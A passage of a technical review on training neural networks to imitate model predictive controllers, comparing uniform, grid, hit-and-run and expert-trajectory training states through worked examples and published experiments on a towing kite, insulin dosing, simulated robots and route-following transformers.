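The training states were sampled uniformly, but this check measures the error on states the learner reached in its own runs. About 45 runs exceeded η somewhere, though they may still have been stable, since the bound is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The 99% figure also assumes that starting states are drawn uniformly from the feasible set. If a plant nearly always starts in one corner of the set, its failure rate could be much higher.

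### From samples to the states between them

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical check with a condition on the training states. Take any state x and the nearest training state, a distance r away. Between the two, the expert's action changes by at most L_MPC · r and the learner's by at most L_NN · r, where the two constants limit how steeply each controller responds to the state. If the learner's error at the training states is at most ε_D, its error at x is at most

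(L_MPC + L_NN) · r + ε_D.

To keep this within an allowed error ε, every state needs a training state within a distance of

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

Their main example is another simulated reactor, whose state consists of four concentrations. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the action's range, but only 0.01 at the training states. They estimated L_MPC at 3.15 and rescaled the network's weights during training to keep L_NN below 3.5. This gives δ ≈ 0.006. Each concentration can vary by 0.4, and covering the feasible part of that region required 6,417,883 training states.

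Alsmeier and colleagues then ran the network from 100 new starting states, some of them close to the edge of the region, for 160 steps each. The largest error in the 16,000 evaluations was 0.00086, about a sixtieth of what the design allowed. No run broke a limit, and the network took 0.59 milliseconds per action, compared with 20.73 for the MPC.

On their own, 100 runs without a failure are weak evidence, because a controller that fails from 3% of random starting states would pass such a test about one time in twenty. The theorem is meant to provide stronger assurance, but some of its conditions are hard to verify. The value of L_MPC comes from 10,000 sampled points, and the expert's rule may be steeper somewhere between them. The nearest training state must also lie on the same smooth piece of the expert's rule as x, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone doesn't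 ensure this.

The number of training states grows as (R/δ)ⁿ, where R is the width of the region and n is the number of state variables. At 20.73 milliseconds per solution, the 6.4 million solutions for the reactor take about 37 hours on one processor thread. Reducing the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.03 would halve δ and multiply the computing time by 16, to about 25 days. With six state variables and the same δ, a grid over a box 0.4 wide would need about 290 billion points. The measured error was far below the allowed error, so a much smaller data set might have produced an equally good controller, but the proof wouldn't apply to it.

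The allowed error also restricts the expert. In a second example, a drone that moves only up and down, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 3 newtons in a 60-newton range. By the last step of a 30-step plan, this cut the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%. A longer plan would have cut them further, so they limited the plan to 30 steps.

### How thin uniform data become

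For most networks, the engineer has no bound on the largest error and knows only the average error on the training states, so the coverage ratio C matters again.

Suppose the training states are sampled uniformly from an n-dimensional box, and the learned controller, when it runs the system, visits states uniformly within a smaller box inside it that is one fifth as wide in each dimension. The smaller box contains every state the controller visits but only 1/5ⁿ of the training states, so C is 5ⁿ. That is 125 in three dimensions, 625 for the Furuta pendulum's four state variables, and 15,625 in six dimensions. In the six-dimensional case, about 64 of a million training states fall in the smaller box, and a training loss of 0.0001 guarantees only that the loss in use is below about 1.6.

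States usually cluster near the target, which makes C even larger. If a pendulum with a four-dimensional state spends half its time in a box one twentieth as wide as the region in each dimension, C is at least 80,000.

A large C indicates only a risk that the loss in use will be much higher than the training loss. The two may stay close if a flexible network copies a smooth expert, but this is less likely if the network cannot fit the expert everywhere.

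### Grids, rejection and hit-and-run

Engineers often don't know in advance which states a controller will meet. Milios, Berkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uniform Feasible-Set Sampling for Approximate Linear MPC*, call the uniform distribution a natural baseline then. Sampling uniformly from the feasible set is hard because nobody has a formula for the set. Engineers check whether a state is feasible by trying to solve the MPC problem for it.

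A regular grid is the simplest approach and the obvious one when the expert is a table over grid points, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A grid with b values for each of n state variables has bⁿ points. In *Learning Robustly Stabilizing Explicit Model Predictive Controllers*, Cervellera, Macciò and Parisini studied a heated copper plate with 21 state variables. Two values per variable give 2,097,152 points, and three would give more than 10 billion. They compared the two-value grid with three other ways to place the same number of points: independent random draws, a Sobol' sequence (a fixed sequence designed to fill a cube evenly) and a slanted lattice.

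On 10,000 random test states, the network trained on the grid had an average error of 2.53, while the other three had errors between 0.025 and 0.033. Every variable in the grid was either −3.5 or 3.5, but the test states ranged from −10 to 10, so the grid-trained network had no examples of how the expert's action changes between or beyond those two values. Random draws give each variable millions of different values.

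Two million points leave large gaps in a 21-dimensional cube. If the cube is 20 wide, a comparison of volumes shows that some state must be at least 12 from its nearest sample, however the points are arranged. The stability condition of Cervellera and colleagues requires the largest gap to be small, which no practical number of points could achieve here. The results were probably good because the expert was easy to copy. Its limits keep the two heat sources within 0.1 and 0.05 degrees of their current temperatures, so a learner that left both unchanged would never be off by more than that.

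*Rejection sampling* draws states from a box around the feasible set and discards those for which the solver finds no solution. It works well if the feasible set fills much of the box. Milios and colleagues used it to seek 1,000 feasible states for a linearised chain of one, two or three upright rods, with a motor at each joint and two state variables per rod. With one rod, each feasible state took 12.4 attempts on average. With two rods, 117,653 attempts in eight hours yielded only 465 feasible states. With three rods, 37,455 attempts yielded 3, or one every two hours and 40 minutes.

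*Hit-and-run sampling* avoids most of this waste by moving around inside the feasible set. It starts from one feasible state and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Find the part of the line through the current state in that direction that lies inside the feasible set.
3. Draw the next state evenly from that segment.

If the set is convex and bounded, the distribution of the sampled states approaches uniform as the procedure continues. Consecutive samples are dependent because each lies on a line through the previous one.

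The third step has to draw from the segment on both sides of the current state. Winqvist, Venkitaraman and Wahlberg (2021), in *Learning Models of Model Predictive Controllers using Gradient Data*, print a version that only steps forward. On an interval, this rule would put 41% of the samples in the two outermost tenths, about twice the 20% expected under uniform sampling. Winqvist and colleagues also compute the sampling region explicitly beforehand, which can require too much computation for larger systems.

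Finding the ends of the segment takes the most computation. One method tries random points on the line until it finds a feasible one. Another, bisection, repeatedly halves the interval that contains the end. Milios and colleagues instead compute the largest step along the line that still has a feasible plan. For a linear system with linear constraints, this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. Each new state therefore takes two queries, one for each end.

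| Solver queries per feasible state | One rod | Two rods | Three rods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection from a box | 12.4 | unfinished after 8 hours | unfinished after 8 hours |
| Hit-and-run, random tries on the line | 6.3 | 17.1 | 23.5 |
| Hit-and-run, bisection | 23.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Hit-and-run, linear program | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The difference in time is larger than the difference in queries, because solvers take longest on problems without a solution. With three rods, an infeasible attempt took 0.68 seconds, a feasible one 0.2 and a linear program 0.15. Random tries on the line therefore took about 15 seconds per state. The linear programs took 0.3 seconds per state, plus 0.2 to compute the expert's action.

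This shortcut depends on the feasible set being convex. Pendulum swing-up is nonlinear, so a line may leave its feasible set and re-enter it, and a linear program would not find the separate pieces. A faster sampler also leaves C unchanged. Drawing uniform states more quickly does not change the share of them that falls where the learner will go.

### When the learner is too simple for its expert

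A system with one state variable shows how uniform states can make a controller worse. The next state is

x' = 1.5x + u,

so x grows by half at each step if the controller does nothing. The expert plays u = −x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. When x is above 1 the expert therefore plays −1, and the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2. The expert can recover from any state between −2 and 2 and from none outside, which makes this interval the natural region for uniform sampling.

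The learner is linear and plays u = −kx. Regression with squared error sets k to the average of x times the clipped x, divided by the average of x². The problem is symmetric, so the positive half is enough:

k = (∫₀¹ x² dx + ∫₁² x dx) / ∫₀² x² dx = (1/3 + 3/2) / (8/3) = 11/16.

This learner multiplies x by 1.5 − 11/16 = 0.8125 at each step.

Training on expert trajectories that start between −1 and 1 gives k = 1 instead. On these trajectories, the expert halves x at every step and its action is never clipped, so all the data satisfy u = −x and the learner also halves x. Starting from 0.8, the learner trained on uniform samples reaches 0.100 after ten steps, while the one trained on trajectories reaches 0.0008.

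The ranking reverses if we test the two learners on uniform states. The mean squared error over the interval from −2 to 2 is 0.036 for k = 11/16 and 0.167 for k = 1. Regression on uniform states reduced the large errors in the outer half of the interval but left the correction weak near zero, where the controller spends nearly all its time.

In the outer half, the trajectory-trained learner outputs actions beyond ±1, but if the motor clips them at its limit, the result is exactly what the expert would do. This match is luck, because with another expert the straight line could just as well have continued in the wrong direction.

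The sampled region also affects whether x shrinks. Sampling uniformly between −a and a, with a at least 1, gives k = (3a² − 1)/(2a³), and x shrinks only if k is above 0.5. With a = 3, k is about 0.48 and x grows by 1.9% a step. The extra training states lie outside the region from which the expert can recover. An MPC that has to end its plan at the target would fail to find a solution there, but a clipped formula returns an action for every x, so the engineer would get no warning.

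The conflict disappears, and uniform sampling has the advantage, if the learner can represent the clip, for example with one parameter for the slope and one for the limit. Uniform states between −2 and 2 determine both parameters, so the learner matches the expert everywhere and reaches 0.0008 from 0.8. The trajectories from within ±1 determine the slope, but they give only a lower bound on the limit, equal to the largest recorded action.

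Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no choice of its parameters reproduces the true rule. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the example of a linear model for a quadratic function. The line that best fits x² has a slope of 1 for states between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 between 1 and 2, so the fitted line depends on the training states even with unlimited data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the best correction for large samples is to weight each training example by the density of its state in use divided by the density of that state in training.

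That weight is d(x)/μ(x), the ratio whose largest value is C. If the states in use in the clipped example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, training states inside that interval have weight 2, those outside have weight 0, and the weighted regression gives k = 1. For a controller, however, d is unknown until training ends.

With a well-specified model, the weights do more harm than good. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a broad class of such models, ordinary unweighted fitting is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The ratio d(x)/μ(x) may even be unbounded. For a linear learner with one gain, their error bound is proportional to

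(average of x² in use) / (average of x² in training), divided by the number of samples.

Suppose the expert played −x everywhere, without clipping, and the recorded actions contained some noise. If training states are spread between −2 and 2 and states in use between −1 and 1, the first fraction is (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4. Uniform sampling over the wider interval would need only a quarter as many samples as training on the states in use, even though C is 2, which would suggest a disadvantage. The wider interval helps because the expert's actions are larger far from zero, while the noise stays the same.

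Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to count as approximately well-specified. But networks that copy an MPC are often small, because they have to run quickly on cheap hardware, and the rule they copy changes slope wherever a limit becomes active. Only an experiment that changes nothing but the training states can show whether such a network is closer to the linear learner or to the one that can represent the clip.

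### When the expert has two equally good actions

More data and a larger network do not help if the expert has several best actions in the same state and picks among them arbitrarily. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) show this with a one-step problem in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*. Applying action u in state x leads to the next state x² − u², and the MPC minimises the sum of the squares of the current and next states. Both u = x and u = −x bring the next state to zero, so both are optimal. The solver returns one or the other depending on its initial guess, which the researchers chose at random.

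Researchers sampled states uniformly between −1 and 1 and trained a network by behaviour cloning. The network could represent either solution, but it learned to play approximately 0 in every state, even with 10,000 samples, because playing 0 minimises the average squared loss. If the learner plays x, its loss is 0 when the recorded action is x and (2x)² when it is −x, which averages 2x². If it plays 0, its loss is x² in both cases. The optimal action therefore has twice the training loss of an action that the expert never takes, and additional samples only make the estimate of the average loss more accurate.

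The damage is mild in this problem because playing 0 still moves x to x², which is closer to zero. It would be worse for a symmetric pendulum hanging at rest. Swinging it up to the left is as good as swinging it up to the right, and the two first actions average to zero, so the pendulum would never start to move. Expert trajectories have the same problem if the solver sometimes goes left and sometimes right from that state.

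Milios and colleagues also simulated a robot that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. Passing on either side can be equally good, and the average of the two headings leads straight into it. They trained on 3,262 states from two regular grids, the finer one around the obstacle, and tested 500 runs of 100 steps. The robot was inside the obstacle at 861 steps under behaviour cloning. With a different training loss, this fell to 108. (Some of these steps were unavoidable, because some runs started too close to the obstacle.)

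The alternative loss of Milios and colleagues adds an action's immediate cost to the predicted value of the state it leads to, rather than comparing the action with a recorded one. The prediction comes from a second network, trained beforehand to approximate the MPC's *value function*, the lowest total cost the MPC can achieve from a given state. This value is unique even when the best action is not. In the one-step problem, the part of the loss that depends on the action is (x² − u²)². It is zero for u = x and u = −x, and x⁴ for u = 0, so the learner can settle on either solution. The method requires a good estimate of the value function and a model of the system, and the MPC already contains the model.

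Their proof that the learner converges to an optimal controller assumes that at least one optimal controller is continuous, but near an obstacle there may be none. A robot slightly left of the centre line should pass on the left, and one slightly right of it should pass on the right. An ordinary network is continuous, so somewhere between the two it must output "straight ahead". If the solver always chooses the same side in a tie, the network no longer averages left and right labels there, but the optimal controller still jumps from one side to the other.

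The jump also limits guarantees that require an error bound to hold everywhere. If the expert's action jumps by J and the learner's slope is at most L, the learner's error exceeds ε in a band at least (J − 2ε)/L wide. For a jump of 1, an allowed error of 0.05 and a maximum slope of 3.5, the band is at least about 0.26 wide, however many training states are used.

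## Experiments that change only the training states

An experiment can test how the choice of training states affects a real network by keeping the expert, the network and the number of examples fixed and changing only where the states come from. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021) made this comparison for a kite that tows a boat, and drew a firm conclusion from it. The comparison takes up one page of their paper on verifying controllers, *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*.

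### The towing kite

The kite's state consists of three angles, two for its position and one for its heading. The action is a steering deflection, which the controller updates every 0.15 seconds. The kite should pull as hard as possible without sinking below 100 metres, and it pulls hardest close to that limit. The expert is an MPC that plans 40 steps (6 seconds) ahead and accounts for both strong and weak wind.

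Both training sets contain 80,000 states, each with the MPC's action. For the uniform set, Karg and colleagues drew states evenly from the feasible set. For the trajectory set, they let the MPC fly the kite 200 times in simulation, with random wind, and recorded all 400 states of each one-minute flight. They then trained five networks on each set. Each network had six layers of 30 neurons, or about 4,800 weights. They tested the networks on 20,000 new states of each kind, and the table gives the mean squared errors, averaged over the five networks trained on each set.

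| | Error on uniform states | Error on expert states |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on uniform states | 0.0048 | 0.1642 |
| Trained on expert trajectories | 0.2105 | 0.0087 |

The networks do well only on the kind of state they trained on. On uniform states, the trajectory-trained networks have 44 times the error of the uniform-trained ones. On expert states, the uniform-trained networks have 19 times the error of the trajectory-trained ones.

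The trajectory-trained networks predictably fail on uniform states, since the expert's flights leave much of the feasible set empty. The uniform-trained networks' error is 34 times as large on expert states as on uniform ones, which is harder to explain because their training states surround the expert's paths. The coverage inequality limits this increase to a factor of C, so C must be at least 34. This means that some part of the feasible set contains at least 34 times as large a share of the expert's states as of the uniform ones.

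That part may be the thin layer just above the height limit. The MPC often flies the kite there, and its steering probably has to react sharply to keep the kite from sinking further. A uniform sample of 80,000 states is about as dense as a grid with 43 values per angle, so it puts few states in such a layer. Karg and colleagues do not report where the errors occurred, so this is a guess.

The trajectory-trained networks also had a lower training error than the uniform-trained networks, but a higher error (0.0087 against 0.0048) when each was tested on new states of the kind it was trained on. One reason may be that successive states of a flight are correlated.

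### Is poor coverage "not critical"?

The networks trained on the expert's trajectories cover the feasible set poorly, but Karg and colleagues conclude that this is "not critical" because the learner will operate only near those trajectories.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the learner spends a share p of its time in states that resemble the uniform sample and the rest in states that resemble the expert's. The average errors of the two kinds of network are then

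uniform-trained: 0.0048p + 0.1642(1 − p),

trajectory-trained: 0.2105p + 0.0087(1 − p).

The average errors are equal at p = 0.43. The trajectory-trained networks have the lower average error unless the kite spends more than 43% of its time scattered across the feasible set, which is unlikely under a working controller.

But the expert's test states come from flights that the expert controlled, so the error of 0.0087 does not measure how well the network steers slightly off those paths, where its own mistakes will take it. The error of 0.2105 shows that its steering gets worse somewhere in the feasible set, but not how far from the paths. The numbers in the table could come from a network that stays accurate within five degrees of the expert's paths, which would probably be safe, or from one that goes wrong after half a degree, which might not be.

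The flights also started from narrow ranges of 28 to 30 degrees for one position angle, −10 to 10 for the other, and −2 to 2 for the heading. The state limits allow ranges 90, 180 and 360 degrees wide, so the starting states fill about one part in 36,000 of the permitted box. Their share of the feasible set is larger, because the height limit excludes part of the box. The kite visits many other states in the minute that follows, and the random wind spreads the flights out, but no training or test flight includes a recovery from a bad launch.

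Karg and colleagues did test the trajectory-trained networks in closed loop. When generating the training data, they made the MPC keep the kite a few metres above the real limit as a safety margin. For each margin, they trained a network on 80,000 states and tested it in 1,388 one-minute simulated flights.

| Safety margin | Flights that stayed above 100 m | Average pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 of 1,388 | 227.5 kN |
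| 2 m | 1,380 of 1,388 | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 1,385 of 1,388 | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1,387 of 1,388 | 222.2 kN |

Without a margin, the network broke the limit in more than half of the flights. Imitation error explains only part of this, because the MPC itself often dips slightly below the limit when it has no margin. With a margin of 4 metres, only three of 1,388 flights broke the limit, and the pull fell by 1.5%. By a theorem in the paper, this result implies with near certainty that at least 98% of such flights stay above the limit.

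The network also worked under conditions that were absent from its training data. The MPC computed the training examples from the exact state, but in the test flights the network used estimates from noisy measurements. When a delay of 65 milliseconds was added to simulate a slow microcontroller, the network with the 6-metre margin still succeeded in 1,374 flights. Karg and colleagues also drew the wind and the starting angles from three other distributions, and the 4-metre network succeeded in at least 1,385 flights each time. However, all three distributions were concentrated in or right next to the original starting range.

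They report no flights for the uniform-trained networks, so the two training methods can be compared on imitation error but not on closed-loop performance. The uniform-trained networks had 19 times the error on expert states and would probably have flown worse from the usual starts, though they might have flown better from random feasible states. The reported flights support the "not critical" claim for a kite that starts in the usual range and meets ordinary wind, but the claim is untested beyond that.

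### Placing more states where the expert's action changes quickly

An engineer can also take training states from closed-loop runs and then change their density. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* for an MPC that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the MPC computes a dose from eight numbers, including blood glucose, its rate of change and the insulin still active in the body. A network that copied the MPC could run inside an insulin pump.

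Castillo and colleagues simulated 100 virtual patients for a total of 4.5 million days, with random meals and exercise, and obtained about 1.3 billion state-dose pairs. Common states dominate such data, so a network trained on it can perform poorly in rare states.

Their remedy is to go through the pairs one at a time and keep a pair only if it differs enough from every pair kept so far. They measure the difference between the pairs (x₁, u₁) and (x₂, u₂), where u is the dose, as

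J = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ S_x (x₁ − x₂) + S_u (u₁ − u₂)².

The first term is a squared distance between the states, scaled by how much each variable varies in the data. The second term compares the doses. A new pair stays in the set if J between it and the nearest kept pair exceeds a threshold J*. Castillo and colleagues call the result an *optimally sampled dataset*.

If S_u is zero, the doses have no influence and the kept states are roughly evenly spaced. If S_u is positive, two neighbouring states can both stay in the set when the expert doses them differently. With a single state variable, S_x = 1 and a dose that changes by g per unit of state, kept states are at least

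√(J* / (1 + S_u g²))

apart. For J* = 1 and S_u = 0.01, the minimum spacing is 1 where the dose is constant, 0.71 where g is 10, and 0.10 where g is 100.

Castillo and colleagues first evaluated the sets without using a network. For each of the 1.3 billion original pairs, they found the nearest kept pair and compared the two doses. The permitted doses span a range of 1,000.

| Training set | Pairs kept | Average dose gap | Largest dose gap |
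|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, J* = 0.5 | 26.2 million | 4.91 | 279.75 |
| Evenly spaced, J* = 0.1 | 114.4 million | 1.78 | 298.76 |
| Denser where doses change, J* = 1 | 21.8 million | 0.68 | 6.45 |
| Denser where doses change, J* = 0.25 | 83.3 million | 0.28 | 3.26 |

Training on four times as many evenly spaced states did not reduce the largest gap. This may be because the dose jumps when the MPC switches to a different forecast, which it does when the rate of change of glucose crosses a threshold.

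The gaps in the last two rows are small partly because of how the pairs were selected and matched. "Nearest" here means the smallest J, which includes the difference in dose, so the search favours pairs with similar doses. The filter also limits the gap, because a pair whose dose differed from all the others by more than √(J*/S_u) would itself have been added to the set. With S_u = 0.01, as in these rows, that limit is 10 for J* = 1 and 5 for J* = 0.25. A controller doesn't know the correct dose in advance, so it could not search this way.

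Castillo and colleagues ran a fairer test by training networks of the same design on several sets and measuring their errors on the 114.4 million evenly spaced states. Training sets that were denser where doses change reduced the error by 50% at J* = 0.5 and by 25% at J* = 0.25, compared with evenly spaced sets. The gain probably shrinks because finer even spacing also begins to capture the steep changes in dose. They also report a fourfold improvement in accuracy over the raw data.

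Some of that gain may come from having more data, because a positive S_u also enlarges the training set. At S_u = 0.01, the set grows by about 76% for J* = 0.5 and by 57% for J* = 0.25. The choice of test states also matters. An evenly spaced test set gives rare states far more weight than they have in a patient's day, which puts the network trained on raw data at a disadvantage. Testing this way makes medical sense because very low glucose is both rare and dangerous. But the raw data might have produced much better results on a test set that resembled ordinary days, as the expert trajectories did for the kite.

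Castillo and colleagues treat their evenly spaced sets as equivalent to the uniform hit-and-run sampling that Winqvist, Venkitaraman and Wahlberg (2020) proposed in *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control*. But hit-and-run sampling moves through the whole feasible set, whereas Castillo and colleagues thinned out states that the MPC had reached in closed loop. Their experiment therefore compares ways to distribute training states within the region the expert reaches, and can't show whether states outside that region would help or harm. Winqvist and colleagues had left open whether samples should come from full trajectories instead of isolated points.

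Two networks trained on optimally sampled datasets have since dosed insulin in clinical trials. The method can evidently produce a usable controller, but the trials do not show how much the choice of training states contributed.

### Distorted expert data

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (NeurIPS 2024), Seo, Lee and colleagues kept the expert's actions correct but changed how often each state appeared in the data. They trained learners on the distorted data and then put the learners in control. Their main tests use three simulated robots that have to move forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, which resembles a flat, two-legged cheetah. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the expert.

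In one experiment, Seo and colleagues varied which part of the expert's run most of the training states came from. They drew the time steps from beta distributions, which can favour the beginning, middle or end of the run. The first column of the table gives each distribution's share of draws from the first fifth of a run, and the other columns give the average scores of plain behaviour cloning.

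| Draws from the first fifth | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (mostly early) | 31.0 | 61.5 | 72.7 |
| 20% (even over time) | 28.9 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| 2% (mostly middle) | 27.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.03% (mostly late) | 26.8 | 8.1 | 2.4 |

Data drawn evenly over time come close to the expert's visitation distribution, but for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, mostly early data gave more than twice the score. Hopper's score hardly changed. A learner has to get through the start of a run before it can use what it learned about the rest, so early examples are probably worth more than their share of the expert's time suggests. The mostly late data did include some early states, because Seo and colleagues added the first state of every run and some complete runs.

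A calculation in the paper's appendix shows how such a distortion can hide a serious fault. It adapts Ross and Bagnell's example of a learner that errs only at the first step. This learner loses 10 of 100 steps on average, exactly what the bound T²ε gives for its mistake rate of 0.001. If the data collector records the first state only a tenth as often, the measured rate falls to 0.0001 and the formula gives 1, although the learner still loses 10 steps on average.

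Seo and colleagues also divided the states into those near a reference state and those farther away. Raising the near group's share from 10% to 90% hurt behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah, where its score fell from 49.3 to 15.5, but helped it on Walker2d, where its score rose from 18.9 to 30.4.

Their method, DrilDICE, tries to undo the damage with weights. Shimodaira's weights, d(x)/μ(x), require the unknown distribution d of states in use, so DrilDICE looks for an unfavourable but plausible d instead. It alternates between two steps:

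1. Find the distribution d that maximises E_d[ℓ] − α · D(d, μ), where ℓ is the learner's current loss in each state, D measures how far d is from the data, and α sets how strongly to penalise that distance.
2. Retrain the learner with each example weighted by d(x)/μ(x).

In the first step, d must also be a distribution that some controller could produce. A controller can't be in a state often unless it often starts there or arrives there from other states. This condition is the *Bellman flow constraint*. Checking it requires a record of the state that followed each action, but no new runs. Without this constraint and the penalty, the worst d would put all its weight on the single state with the largest error.

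DrilDICE had the best average score of six methods in 28 of the 30 settings that distorted the robots' data by state, action or time. With mostly late data, it raised Walker2d's score from 8.1 to 48.2, but HalfCheetah's only from 2.4 to 5.7. DrilDICE reweights existing examples and can't supply missing ones. Its scores also depend heavily on the distance measure it uses. With data drawn evenly over time, it scored 81.2 on Walker2d with one measure and 51.9 with another, while behaviour cloning scored 29.0.

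A simpler task, Four Rooms, shows how the distortion harms the learner, which has to find its way through a grid of cells. One of the rooms makes up only 8.9% of the expert's data. Seo and colleagues raised its share to 40% and used a learner too limited to fit every cell, because one that fitted them all would not be affected. Behaviour cloning then chose the expert's action in 26 of that room's 27 cells but did worse elsewhere. DrilDICE raised the average score from 88.5 to 95.0, and the average over the worst quarter of runs from 55.3 to 80.2.

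Lower imitation error did not always mean a higher score. In another Four Rooms setting, a method without the flow constraint chose a wrong action in 7.9% of the states it reached and scored 90.8, while DrilDICE was wrong in 8.3% and scored 95.0. In the robot tasks, Seo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mean squared error and score. The kite and diabetes comparisons both rank training sets by imitation error, so their rankings may not hold for closed-loop performance.

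### Shortest paths, random walks and detours

The same choice arises in a discrete form in route-following, where the state is a position on a street map and a destination. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to give directions in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as "east, north". Some models trained on shortest paths, some on "noisy" shortest paths that imitate changing traffic, and some on random walks.

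In the test, the model drove from an origin to a destination, but at each step its chosen turn had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal one. The table shows the share of rides that remained valid. The destination could still be reached after every detour, so a perfect navigator would score 1.00 throughout.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
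| Trained on shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Without detours, the test would have shown no difference between training on shortest paths and training on random walks. A second version of the test replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the model trained on shortest paths completed 66% of its rides. Its training sequences average about 41 symbols, or roughly 38 turns, and the chance that 38 turns pass without a detour is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. The completion rate is close to that figure, so the model may have failed on almost every ride that included a detour.

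This experiment changes the model size and the amount of data as well as the training states. The random-walk model has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 91 million sequences, while the shortest-path model has 89 million parameters and trained on 2.9 million sequences. The noisy-path model helps to separate these effects. It has 1.5 billion parameters, like the random-walk model, and trained on 31 million sequences, but it was no more robust than the shortest-path model. Evidently, neither a larger model nor ten times as much data of nearly the same kind is enough to make a model robust to detours.

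The expert's rule also changes, and no comparison in the paper isolates that effect. A shortest path shows one good turn at each intersection, while a random walk shows many of the legal turns, including ones that lead away from the destination. A model trained on random walks therefore learns more about which turns are legal than about which ones a driver should take. This helps on the detour test, which scores whether a ride is valid, not how short it is. On rides without detours, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. An experiment closer to uniform sampling would start from random intersections and still record the shortest route from each.

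Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, using models that other researchers had trained. When a random legal move replaced the model's choice 10% of the time, a model trained on championship games completed 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for a model trained on synthetic games. Here too, the two sets of games differ in both the positions they contain and how the players choose their moves.

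Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from having learned the true street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. In certain situations, the model's signal for its own position weakened, and it then sometimes confused one intersection with another and made an illegal turn. Artificially strengthening the signal made illegal turns much less likely.

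The signal weakened most sharply late in a ride, when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the states in a test with randomly chosen origins and destinations, so C is at least 54. Beckmann and colleagues found that repeated detours did harm because they kept the taxi far from its destination for a long time, while a single forced turn did no special harm. The random walks had covered the intersections well, but not the combinations of position, destination and elapsed moves.

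### Where the designs agree and disagree

Karg and colleagues prefer expert trajectories for the kite, while the street-map results seem to favour a wider spread of states. Much of this conflict comes from which states were used for testing. If the kite networks had been tested on uniform states, the ones trained on uniform samples would have won easily. If the street-map tests had not included detours, the models trained on shortest paths would have seemed just as reliable as the one trained on random walks. In both cases the learner did well where its training data were dense, and the choice of test states determined which learner looked better.

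A harder disagreement is over whether training states should follow the expert's own distribution. Karg and colleagues treat that distribution as the right target because a good learner stays near the expert. But Seo and colleagues' robots did better with data that overrepresented the start of each run, and Castillo and colleagues reduced the error by adding states where the dose changes quickly. Neither improvement required states outside the expert's reach. An engineer who prefers expert data therefore still has to decide how much weight to give each part of a run.

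None of the four studies combines all the features that a direct answer would need.

| | Includes states away from the expert's paths | Same number of training states | Compares learners in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karg and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Castillo and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Seo and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Vafa and colleagues | yes | no | yes |

The missing experiment for the kite would take little effort, since it only requires flying both kinds of network from the usual starts and from random feasible states, and recording the states they reach. Those records would also show how far the learner strays from the expert's paths, a distance assumed to be small in the "not critical" argument.

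## Overfitting and correlated states in trajectory data

The kite networks trained on the MPC's flights fitted their training data better than new flights, and they failed on states scattered across the feasible set. Engineers often call both problems overfitting, although the causes differ. A learner can memorise a sample that is too small, or it can fit its sample well but then meet states unlike those it was trained on.

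### Two faults under one name

| | Training error | Error on new expert trajectories | Closed-loop performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised a small sample | low | high | usually poor |
| Fitted the wrong distribution well | low | low | poor where the data are thin |

More demonstrations of the same kind help prevent memorising, but they would not have helped the learner trained only on the line y = 0, which already copied every demonstration perfectly.

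Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, recorded both faults on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of network on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, measured their errors on training demonstrations and on 25 others, and compared these errors with the results of 930 runs on the real arm.

ACT, a network that predicts 100 actions at a time, memorised its data when trained on few demonstrations. Trained on 12, it fitted them almost perfectly but succeeded in 1 of 40 runs. Trained on 100, it fitted them less closely but succeeded in 37 of 40. Held-out error, unlike training error, was lower for the network that succeeded more often.

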